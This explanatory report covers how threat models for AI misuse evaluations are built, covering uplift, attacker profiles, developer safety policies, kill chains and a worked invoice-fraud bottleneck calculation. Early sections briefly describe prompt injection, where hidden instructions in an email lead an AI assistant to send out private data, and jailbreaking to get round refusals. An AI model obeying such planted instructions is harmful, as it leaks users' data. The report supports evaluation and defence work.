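# How threat models for AI misuse evaluations are built, and what domain experts and operators add

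## What a misuse threat model is and what evaluators use it for

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. A threat model for AI misuse also identifies where an AI model could help. AI developers and government institutes write these threat models before they run a misuse evaluation, which tests how much an AI model could help someone cause deliberate harm. They use the threat model to decide what the test should measure and how to interpret the result.

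The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Developers have focused on the most serious of these. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes tests that typically check whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction or sophisticated cyber operations. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risk assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

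Evaluators try to measure uplift, the improvement an AI model gives an attacker over the tools already available. A model that recites a textbook, for example, gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) takes the available tools to be open documents, search engines and ordinary software. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls much the same idea marginal risk and explicitly counts existing AI models among the tools. If the baseline includes last year's model, each new release may show only a small uplift even while the uplift over a search engine keeps growing.

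### Two meanings of threat modelling

In AI, "threat modelling" can refer to two exercises. One deals with attacks on the AI system itself. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in an email, which a company's AI assistant reads and follows, sending out private data. The other exercise, which is the one relevant to misuse evaluation, deals with cases where the AI system does what its user wants and someone else is harmed.

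*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, makes this distinction in its statement of scope. It excludes data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) and prompt injection (the hidden-instruction trick above), and covers how far a model can advance an adversary along a path to misuse. NIST also separates the two in its other work. Its draft cybersecurity profile for AI has one focus area for securing AI systems and another for thwarting attacks that rely on AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may split its incident-response guide along similar lines, with a separate part for misuse and malfunction.

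The two exercises overlap because an attacker often has to defeat a model's safeguards before the model will help. NIST calls it unauthorised use when someone with a legitimate account "jailbreaks" the model, meaning that they word requests to get around its refusals. It calls it unauthorised access when someone breaks into the developer's network and steals the model's weights, the numbers that define it. A stolen model can be used for any kind of misuse, so NIST wants developers to consult their misuse threat models when they decide how well to guard the weights.

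An evaluator who confuses threat models can choose a tool that tests for the wrong thing. CSET reviewed 23 resources for AI red-teaming, in which people are assigned to act as attackers to find weaknesses or dangerous capabilities, and argued that every such tool has a threat model built into its design. NVIDIA's Garak, for instance, centres on prompt injection. An evaluator who ran Garak to find out whether a model helps criminals would instead learn mainly about the model's vulnerability to prompt injection.

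The first meaning is older and comes from software engineers, who drew up threat models to work out how an intruder might break into a program. Misuse evaluation borrowed much of their vocabulary. It also borrowed the scenario from national security, where planners describe an attack in enough detail to prepare for it. NIST's draft shows both influences. It recommends penetration testing and bounty programs modeled on those of software vendors, and it refers developers to the US government's Homeland Security Planning Scenarios for chemical and biological risks.

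A software engineer who models threats to a program can read the program, but an AI developer who models misuse has no equivalent advantage. The developer knows one of the attacker's tools very well but may know almost nothing about the rest of the operation, most of which happens in laboratories, banks or other people's networks. Domain experts and operators can fill this gap.

A domain expert, such as a virologist or a malware researcher, has technical knowledge of the relevant field. An operator has planned, carried out, investigated or countered real operations. Operators include fraud investigators, counter-terrorism officers, military planners and penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. A virologist can judge whether a model's answer is correct and which procedures beginners fail at, but may not know how a violent group recruits, hides its purchases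 or breaks up. A counter-terrorism officer may know all of that but be unable to judge the answer. Some people are both experts and operators, though this is more common in computer security than in biology, where hardly anyone has lawful experience of the whole operation.

NIST makes a related division. It expects subject-matter experts to analyse how a model might improve an actor's performance on particular technical tasks, and it credits government bodies and law enforcement with "unique insights" into threat actors and past incidents. Its line runs between those who hold sensitive information and those who don't, which is not quite the line between operators and domain experts. (The word "operator" also has another sense in AI policy. In the incident practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*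 recounts, the operator is whoever runs an AI agent.)

### From harm to decision

A misuse threat model starts with a harm, such as a biological attack with many casualties. One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, begins with catastrophic outcomes and then describes scenarios that could be enough to cause them. Starting with the harm keeps evaluators from testing whatever is easiest and then looking for a danger to attach to it.

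Evaluators next write the attacker profile, which specifies the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Developers' frameworks often name individuals or groups with a basic technical background, so the attacker here is a novice. The evaluators then lay out the attack path, which is the series of steps, with branches and loops, that leads from the intention to the harm. NIST points out that harm often requires a chain of tasks and that a model helps with only some of them. The rest may depend on physical equipment or on a way to distribute the result.

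The path to an attack has a bottleneck, a step that limits how often or how well the whole attack succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example in which experts believe that novices fail because they lack hands-on laboratory (wet-lab) skills. If the experts are right, help with the other steps changes little while the lab work remains hard. Evaluators should therefore test whether a model can help novices complete laboratory procedures, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones.

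Evaluators choose from three main kinds of test. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer gives to the model and usually scores. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model in an open-ended way. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that each of these methods carries different assumptions about the attacker. Benchmarks are broad and easy to repeat, but they capture little of how a real person asks, fails and asks again. Uplift trials measure the person and the model together, which is closer to what evaluators want to know, but the results depend on the kind of person who took part.

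Evaluators compare test results with a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. For biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can base the threshold on human expertise. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key tasks, expertise is still a bottleneck. The Forum acknowledges that this approach assumes people well below expert level pose no unacceptable risk. Test scores cannot confirm that assumption about attackers. The developer then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, test further or hold the model back.

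In practice the order is less tidy. Developers sometimes run an uplift trial early, to check whether the supposed bottleneck is one.

When a model fails a bottleneck test, the developer concludes that the whole attack remains hard. That conclusion depends on the claim that the attacker cannot avoid the step, so there is good reason to check that claim. CSET illustrates the problem with a bank that hires a red team to find out whether its vault is secure. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears a con artist who talks an employee into opening the door. Suppose it plans for burglars when the real danger is the con artist. The team is skilled but cannot open the vault, so the bank feels safer than it did before the test. The results cannot reveal the mistake, because every observation in them is accurate.

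The same can happen in the biological example. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing a model's help with building a weapon differs from testing its help with stealing one. If an attacker is more likely to steal a weapon than build one, even a flawless laboratory trial with novices is irrelevant to the danger, and doubling the number of participants would only make its result more precise.

### What NIST asks developers to do

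NIST's draft AI 800-1 sets out a version of this reasoning as voluntary guidance for companies that develop "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models with both useful and harmful applications. The first of its seven objectives is to identify risks, which NIST wants developers to do before they train the model.

Since the model does not exist yet, developers first forecast its capabilities from "proxy models", similar systems already in public use. They then list what NIST calls threat profiles. Each profile names the actors, the chain of tasks they must complete to cause the harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. One capability can require several profiles. A criminal organisation and a state might both want software that finds security flaws automatically, but NIST treats these as separate threats because the two actors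 would use the software differently. Developers should record how they chose the profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate, and should plan for adding more.

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST wants the estimate to consider how many malicious actors may exist, how willing they are, what tools they already have, and what obstacles they face regardless of AI, such as controls on materials. It also suggests that developers compare their past predictions with the proxy models' actual effects in the world, where they can. This is sensible but demanding, because few organisations like to publish forecasts they got wrong.

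The draft is less firm about whom to consult. Developers should inform their threat profiles with "real data, case studies, or expert opinions". Because these are alternatives, a team could follow the recommendation without consulting anyone outside the organisation. In the appendix on chemical and biological risk, NIST goes further and says that organisations typically benefit from working with subject-matter experts, and that government can supply suitable threat profiles. NIST also says that detailed profiles are mainly necessary when a model may extend what malicious actors can do, and that a comparison with existing models will usually suffice otherwise.

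NIST appears never to have finalised AI 800-1. According to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the first draft came out in July 2024 and drew comments from more than 70 experts. The second followed in January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page, lists the document as a second public draft, but the page dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence of the current status. NIST's list of AI news is better evidence because it runs to October 2026 and includes the second draft but neither a final version nor a replacement. NIST could have finalised the document without announcing it, though that would be odd.

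The later publications cover other topics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026, which deals with one of the three kinds of test and does not cover threat identification. According to The National Law Review, the incident practices of October 2026 concern AI agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, so there is no attacker to model. The office behind AI 800-1 has changed its name twice, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, according to NIST, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still responsible for evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but its most detailed guidance on which attackers to consider remains a draft from January 2025.

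## Describing the attacker

An AI model that can explain why an experiment failed may help a student much more than a virologist, so the uplift an evaluator measures can depend on which group they recruit. Either result can be correct for the group tested, but neither holds for attackers in general.

The same difficulty arises when the evaluator tests the model without human participants. If a model completes a hacking task in 2% of attempts, how reassuring that is depends on how many times the attacker can try. James Zhang observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers say they want realistic tests. But a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker, and an evaluator who doesn't have one in mind has no good reason to give the model five attempts rather than a hundred.

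### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes an attacker profile with six attributes, each divided into tiers. Evaluators would complete the profile before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial so that they cannot adjust their methods to suit the results.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: writes prompts in an ordinary interface. Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model. Advanced: builds tools and workflows around it. Expert: alters the model's weights. Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible. |
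| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed. Aware: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. Educated: can plan an approach. Skilled: carries out the work and fixes problems alone. Authoritative: has intuitive mastery. |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people doing everything. Group: up to about 12, with an informal leader. Specialized: 12 to 30, with defined roles. Structured: 30 to 100, with a central command. Institutional: more than 100, with knowledge that outlasts any member. |
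| Operational infrastructure | General: what anyone can get. Privileged: restricted resources that someone else controls, such as a university laboratory. Dedicated: the attacker's own facilities. Extensive: large facilities that run continuously. |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000. Up to $50,000. Up to $1 million. Up to $10 million. Above $10 million. |
| Time horizon | Under a day. Up to a week. Up to a month. Up to six months. Longer. |

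The evidence behind these tiers is uneven. Zhang adapted the technical sophistication tiers from the skill levels in STIX, a standard that governments and companies use to share information about cyber threats, and checked them against AI courses. The courses are a reasonable guide to the order in which people learn these skills, but they don't show how many attackers have them.

To describe an attacker's domain knowledge, Zhang combines a general model of how adults acquire skill with research on weapons programmes. That research distinguishes between novices, "sub-experts", who know the theory but have no practical experience of weapons work, and experts, who have both theoretical knowledge and practical experience. It also stresses tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on in writing. An attacker who lacks tacit knowledge may gain less from a model's written instructions than the quality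 of those instructions would suggest.

The organisational tiers draw on a study that used 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database to sort terrorist groups by leadership, division of roles and central command. Nothing in that study corresponds to Zhang's highest tier. The infrastructure tiers are based on a distinction used in analysing computer intrusions, between equipment that attackers own and equipment that an intermediary owns and could withdraw.

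There is more data on attackers' money and time. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. Zhang estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few expensive cases.

To estimate how long attackers take, Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases with known dates. About 5% involved less than a day of planning, one in five took ten days or less, and nearly all took under three years. The cyber figures come from the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data cover preparation before an attack, while Mandiant's cover time after a break-in. The two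 sets of durations are therefore not directly comparable. Both sources also leave out attackers who were never caught, who may well be more patient.

The taxonomy is a master's capstone from Tsinghua University, dated June 2026. Zhang assessed it against a published checklist for taxonomies but did not build an evaluation with it or check whether different people would assign the same attacker to the same tiers. Zhang's own examples suggest that they might not. Zhang rates a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces as Intermediate in technical sophistication, but that person is Basic by the definitions above. Zhang also rates a criminal group with rented infrastructure as Dedicated, although that tier requires a group to have its own infrastructure.

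These are small slips, and the profiles are still more informative than "moderately capable actor", which could describe either. The larger gap is that all six attributes describe only what attackers can do. An evaluator who completes the profile still has to estimate how many people fit it and how much they want to cause the harm, both of which NIST asks developers to consider.

### What developers write about attackers

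Zhang also collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies as of 21 April 2026. Only Magic specified the attacker's skill, time and budget. Its policy describes a cyber attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing power.

Several companies define skill by education. Amazon describes a moderately skilled cyber attacker as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations, and Microsoft distinguishes a PhD from a general scientific education in its biological and chemical thresholds. Evaluators can at least use these descriptions to recruit participants. Other descriptions are less specific. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" in its cyber thresholds without explaining the term, and Google DeepMind writes of "low to medium resourced actors". OpenAI defines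 its biological novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but elsewhere refers only to "terrorists" and "professional hackers". Anthropic describes attackers for biological and chemical weapons but not for cyber operations, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe none in either area.

A developer may leave a detailed attacker profile out of its published policy because publishing it could help an attacker. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the profile is confidential or was never written. Zhang found even less public information from major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. Anyone can download those models, and the developers cannot recall them, so a mistake about the attacker is harder to correct after release.

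Two of the main policies have changed since the survey. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The document has a cyber tier for models that give substantial uplift to "small organizations", but its biological and chemical tiers still refer to novices and experts. None of these tiers specifies the attacker's time or budget. The document supplements OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company was still applying in August, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

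Anthropic has several times changed the attacker described in the upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026, the policy referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that version 3.3 replaced the reference to teams. The test is now whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

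This last change, which Anthropic calls a clarification, makes the required capability more concrete, but it also replaces a description of the attacker with one of the model. An evaluator could establish that a model matches a leading specialist without knowing who would use it or what else they would need.

The lower threshold seems to have lost detail too. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) recorded that Anthropic assumed attackers would start with no specialised expertise but have funding and up to a year to invest. The passages Zhang quotes from the April 2026 policy still mention the basic technical background, but not the funding or the year. An evaluator could have designed a trial from the older wording with much less guesswork.

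### RAND's five tiers

The research organisation RAND has a widely used scale that does combine people, money and time, which it made for a different purpose. Its 2024 report on securing AI model weights asks how well a developer must protect a model against theft. The report defines five levels of "operational capacity":

1. amateurs
2. professionals who attack when they see an easy opportunity
3. organised criminal hackers, and insiders such as disgruntled employees
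4. state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies carrying out their routine operations
5. the most capable states, in the handful of operations that matter most to them

RAND's second level of attacker is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. The fifth is roughly 1,000 specialists who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and consulted experts on how feasible each would be for attackers at each level.

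The scale is cumulative, so attackers at each level can do everything that those below them can. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since real attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, staff and access. The simplification is sensible for theft, because a company that can keep out the fourth level can also keep out the third, and RAND can match each level of attacker to a level of security.

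That logic fails when evaluators apply the scale to misuse. Zhang's graduate researcher has advanced biological training and access to a university laboratory but almost no money, while a ransomware group may have a million dollars and no biologist. Each has something the other lacks, so a single scale cannot rank them, and a test based on one is a poor guide to what the other could do. Zhang avoided this problem by letting the six attributes vary independently, while drawing on RAND's definitions for several of them.

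RAND's third level is even less suited to misuse evaluations. RAND grouped criminal hackers, disgruntled employees and well-resourced terrorist organisations together because defending against them costs a similar amount. That cost has no bearing on what these people could do with a model's help, so "level three" would be a nearly useless instruction to someone designing a biological uplift trial.

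Google DeepMind's policy, in the passage that Zhang quotes, distinguishes between who would gain most from misusing a model and who could steal its weights. The company expects low to medium resourced actors to gain the most help with biological and chemical weapons, but considers them unlikely to threaten its weights at the level of RAND's third tier.

### Novices or experts

Even with a good vocabulary for describing attackers, evaluators have to decide which ones to test for, because they cannot run a trial for every combination of tiers. A military planner often has a known enemy, but an AI developer has to choose among many potential attackers, most of whom have not attacked yet.

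Developers have mostly chosen to model novice attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that its members' cyber thresholds largely concern low-skilled attackers and generally do not address how "advanced persistent threats" (highly skilled, well-resourced groups, many of them working for states) might use a model. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its highest cyber threshold includes help for "a well-resourced and expert actor". Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that, in biology, companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, although several also had thresholds for people with a PhD-level education.

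The Forum suggests that advanced groups might matter less because they may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is plausible for a model that mainly explains things, since these groups already employ people with that knowledge. It is less convincing once a model can find new vulnerabilities or do weeks of skilled work, and state-linked groups have already misused commercial models. The second reason seems even weaker. Norms may deter a state from destroying a power grid, but RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 serious operations a year.

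However, the Forum notes that advanced groups may be capable of the greatest harm. It leaves open whether developers should worry more about a small gain for many novices or a gain that lets one actor carry out a large attack.

That comparison can depend on very small probabilities, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000 for each of 10,000 novices, and from 10% to 15% for each of ten expert teams. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.09 from the novices and 0.5 from the experts, so the experts matter more. But if the model raises each novice's chance to one in 10,000, the novices add about 1 and the order reverses. No uplift trial is large enough to distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 10,000, so the choice rests on judgement. The calculation also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful,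 which overstates the novices' importance.

Evaluators have a practical reason to begin with novices, because they know more about them. RAND's experts agreed much more about what less capable attackers could do than about what states could do. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks. A profile of a state attacker would therefore rest on little evidence, and a convincing test would need scarce specialists. These difficulties explain the focus on novices but do less to justify it. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

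Autonomous models complicate the choice. Besides uplift for non-experts, the Frontier Model Forum identifies a model's ability to carry out a whole cyberattack without human intervention as a second common threshold. If a model can do that, the attacker's hacking skill matters much less, but their patience, access to the target and money for computing power still matter. A profile that contains only the word "novice" leaves these out.

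### Two profiles for one harm

A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computer systems for a week could come from a man with a grudge, working alone with a laptop and a subscription to an AI model. It could also come from a criminal group of 15 with its own servers and experience of similar attacks. The table describes both attackers in Zhang's terms and adds a test for each. The test settings are illustrative and not from Zhang.

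| | Lone attacker | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Advanced |
| Prior domain knowledge | Aware | Skilled |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed | Specialized |
| Operational infrastructure | General | Dedicated |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | One day to a week | One to six months |
| **Attempts at each task** | 5 | 100 |
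| **Spending on the model** | $500 | $50,000 |
| **Time in the test** | One week | Repeated sessions over several weeks, to represent months |

Suppose the model succeeds in 2% of attempts at a critical task. If the attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 10% for the lone attacker's five attempts and about 87% for the group's hundred. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model on the same task and reach opposite conclusions because they assumed different attackers.

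The formula probably overstates the group's advantage, since a model that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason. It also assumes that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. This is usually easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. In biology, checking a result may take weeks of laboratory work, so a hundred untested suggestions from a model are much less useful than a hundred attempts with known results.

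However, the group can spend $500 on each attempt while the lone attacker can spend $100, and the larger budget could raise the 2% itself. Zhang cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when evaluators let them process more text. An evaluator who sets a small budget to save money is in effect assuming an attacker with little money.

Evaluators must also choose the length of the test carefully. Participants spend their first hours learning the test environment, so a short session can underestimate what even the lone attacker could do. Evaluators are unlikely to employ 15 people for six months to imitate the group. Zhang suggests dividing the work among participants over several sessions and giving them the knowledge the attacker would already have. Finding participants who resemble the attacker remains a problem of trial design.

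An evaluation that tests only the group can find no uplift even when the model greatly helps the lone attacker. A skilled group may succeed equally often with or without the model, while the lone attacker goes from almost no chance of success to a real one. If the group fails even with the model's help, however, the lone attacker will presumably fail too, since the group is at least as capable on every attribute.

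## Mapping the steps to harm and finding the bottlenecks

Once evaluators have described an attacker, they have to work out the steps that attacker would take and where the attempt would most likely fail. If they leave out a difficult step, they may overrate the danger of a model that helps with every step except that one.

### The Frontier Model Forum's procedure

In its February 2026 report on advanced cyber risks, Frontier Model Forum describes a procedure for building cyber threat models. The cyberattack on a hospital from the previous section can illustrate it.

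The developer uses an established framework for describing cyberattacks to write out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps the attacker must take. The Forum names three frameworks: the Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK and STRIDE. STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme, sorts threats to a program into six types, such as tampering and denial of service. It helps engineers look for weaknesses but does not put an attacker's actions in order, so it is probably the least useful of the three for mapping misuse.

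Next, the developer states what the map assumes about the tools, skills and resources the attack requires, how capable the attacker is, and which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope. These assumptions affect which steps appear on the map. If the hospital has no usable backups, scrambling its records may be enough to shut it down for a week, but good backups add a step because the attacker must destroy them too.

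The developer then writes scenarios, usually starting from the worst outcomes. The Forum suggests studying past disasters (such as the 1988 Morris worm and the 2017 NotPetya attack), surveying domain experts, and holding workshops with AI researchers and security specialists. Each scenario should specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage.

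After writing the scenarios, developers look for the stages where a model's help would be necessary or make a large difference. One method is a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an attack as it unfolds. Developers can also consult sources such as Mandiant's reports on recent intrusions, which describe how attackers currently get in. According to the Forum, such sources help developers understand how AI could make an attack cheaper or less laborious.

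Finally, the developer links each threat model to a test, and later revises the threat model as new evidence arrives. The Forum only tells companies to "consider" making the link explicit, although the tests are the reason for building the threat model. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix bugs in existing software. To treat a high score as relevant to the hospital scenario, the developer would have to argue that a model that can repair code can also find and exploit flaws in it, and that the attacker is currently stopped by being unable to find flaws.

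*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording that states such an argument explicitly. The sample describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. The stated assumption is that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups, so accessible PhD-level advice on those techniques would be a concern. The developer then reports a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions to test that concern. Readers who doubt the assumption can therefore discount the benchmark result.

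The Forum asks developers to find the steps that present the biggest obstacles, but it gives no method for comparing them. Although workshops and exercises produce opinions about which step is hardest, evaluators still need a way to calculate how much each step matters.

### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

The American defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages:

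1. reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target
2. weaponization, in which they prepare a malicious file
3. delivery, for example by email
4. exploitation, in which the file takes advantage of a flaw
5. installation of the attacker's software
6. command and control, in which the attacker steers that software from outside
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing or destroying data

Lockheed Martin developed the Cyber Kill Chain to help defenders stop intrusions. An intruder has to complete every stage of the chain, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. An evaluator can use the same logic to ask which stage stops most attackers today and whether a model would get them past it.

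ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles from reports of real intrusions. Tactics are the attacker's objectives, and techniques are methods of achieving them (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026, *BioVeil MATRIX*). For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email is one technique for it. Attackers need not use every tactic or follow a fixed order.

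The distinction matters for evaluation because attackers can switch techniques. A model may be useless at writing deceptive emails, but an attacker might still get into the network by buying a stolen password. An evaluator has to consider all the techniques the attacker could realistically use before concluding that getting into the network is a bottleneck.

ATT&CK is a catalogue of past attacks, so it is an incomplete guide to new ones. It can include only what attackers did, defenders noticed and somebody reported. It also reflects what attackers found worth doing with the labour they had at the time. A criminal gang that steals a million emails rarely has the staff to read them all, so the record will contain few cases of blackmail based on close reading. A model that reads the emails cheaply could make such cases common.

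Records are also a poor measure of difficulty. A technique may be rare because it is hard, or because something simpler usually works. Evaluators looking for a bottleneck need to know which, and they cannot learn that from a count of past cases.

Biology has far fewer cases to count. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of what AI agents can do in biology, recommends basing threat models on both historical bioterrorism attempts and capabilities that new technology may enable. Considering future capabilities involves some speculation, but relying only on past attempts means assuming that future attackers will work the same way.

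Both cyber frameworks also concentrate on what happens in the target's network. The Cyber Kill Chain starts with reconnaissance and ends when the intruder achieves the objective, so it leaves out recruiting the team beforehand and, in a theft, getting away with the money afterwards.

### A worked example: invoice fraud

In invoice fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and tricks a company into paying a bill into the criminal's bank account. Suppose a group makes 1,000 attempts a year, and each attempt has four steps. All figures in this example are invented.

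| Step | Chance of success | Most that help with this step alone could multiply the total |
|---|---|---|
| Research: learn which supplier a company is about to pay | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| Persuasion: get a clerk to change the supplier's bank details | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Approval: get the payment past the company's checks | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Transfer: receive the money before a bank blocks it | 0.5 | 2 times |

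An attempt's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the group succeeds 20 times a year. If a model doubles the chance of persuading the clerk, the group succeeds 40 times. A model that makes the research certain to work is less dangerous here, because it raises the number of successes only to 25.

Multiplying any one probability by some factor multiplies the total by the same factor. A probability *p* cannot rise above 1, so help with that step alone can multiply the total by at most 1/*p*, as the last column of the table shows. Persuasion has the most room for improvement, so it is the bottleneck.

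Besides how much room for improvement a step has, the evaluator needs to know how much the model improves it. Suppose the model raises persuasion from 0.10 to 0.11 but approval from 0.5 to 0.75, perhaps because it forges convincing paperwork. Better persuasion alone would give 22 successes, while better paperwork alone would give 30. Evaluators should look for steps where attackers often fail and the model makes a real difference.

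*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives preliminary estimates that show a similar pattern in biological evaluations. Uplift is near its ceiling at the ideation stage, where models answer nearly all the available test questions correctly. Over the full chain of steps, uplift remains low and uncertain, and it has not risen steadily from one generation of models to the next. A developer who tested only ideation would see a near-perfect score and learn little about the rest of the attack.

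Now suppose the evaluators show their map to a fraud investigator, who points out that the group can launder only 25 payments a year because it depends on a few people who lend it their bank accounts. Assume the banks recover whatever the group fails to launder. With the model's help in persuasion, the group steals 40 payments but keeps only 25, so the gain from doubling the second step falls from 20 payments to 5.

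The evaluators could not have found this limit in the group's record, because at 20 successes a year the group had spare laundering capacity and had never reached it. Finding such limits is one reason to consult operators.

The limit also changes the value of other kinds of help. If a model only doubled the group's laundering capacity, to 50 payments, the group would gain nothing because it would still have just 20 to launder. If the model only doubled the chance of persuasion, the group would gain 5 payments. If it doubled both, the group would keep all 40, a gain of 20. Evaluators who measured each form of help separately and added the results would miss three quarters of the combined effect.

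The investigator's limit is on the number of payments, which is an imperfect measure of harm. If the 40 payments differ in size, the group will presumably launder the 25 largest, so the money lost could rise by more than a quarter. The group could also cut its attempts from 1,000 to 625 and still receive the 25 payments it can launder, which would save labour and might reduce its risk of arrest. The evaluators need to decide at the start whether to count payments, money or victims.

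### When the steps depend on one another

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The exact chance of completing steps A and B is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B *given that A has succeeded*. An evaluator who tests each step separately usually knows only how often people succeed at B in general, and has to use that rate instead.

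Differences between victims are enough to make this substitution wrong. Suppose that half the companies are careful and half are careless, again with invented figures:

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk changes the bank details | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Payment passes the checks | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The averages match the original example, but most of the clerks who fall for the fraud work at careless companies, where the payment will probably pass the checks too. The chance of completing both steps is therefore 0.074 rather than 0.05, so the group succeeds about 30 times a year instead of 20.

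The model's help also adds less in this case. Suppose it makes the emails convincing enough that clerks at both kinds of company agree 20% of the time. The average chance of persuasion doubles, as before, but successes rise only from about 30 to 40. This is half the gain in the original calculation, because most of the newly deceived clerks work at careful companies whose later checks catch the fraud. An experiment that measured only persuasion would find the same doubling in both cases.

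Other features of real attacks also violate the assumption. A skilled attacker does better at several steps. An attacker who fails with one clerk can try another, so a step with a 10% success rate may be a minor obstacle if failure has few consequences. A step that works half the time but otherwise leads to arrest is a much greater obstacle.

The multiplication is still useful because it shows which assumptions affect the answer. Evaluators can also replace the averages with conditional estimates where they have them. Obtaining the estimates is a separate problem, since for most serious harms they come from expert judgement.

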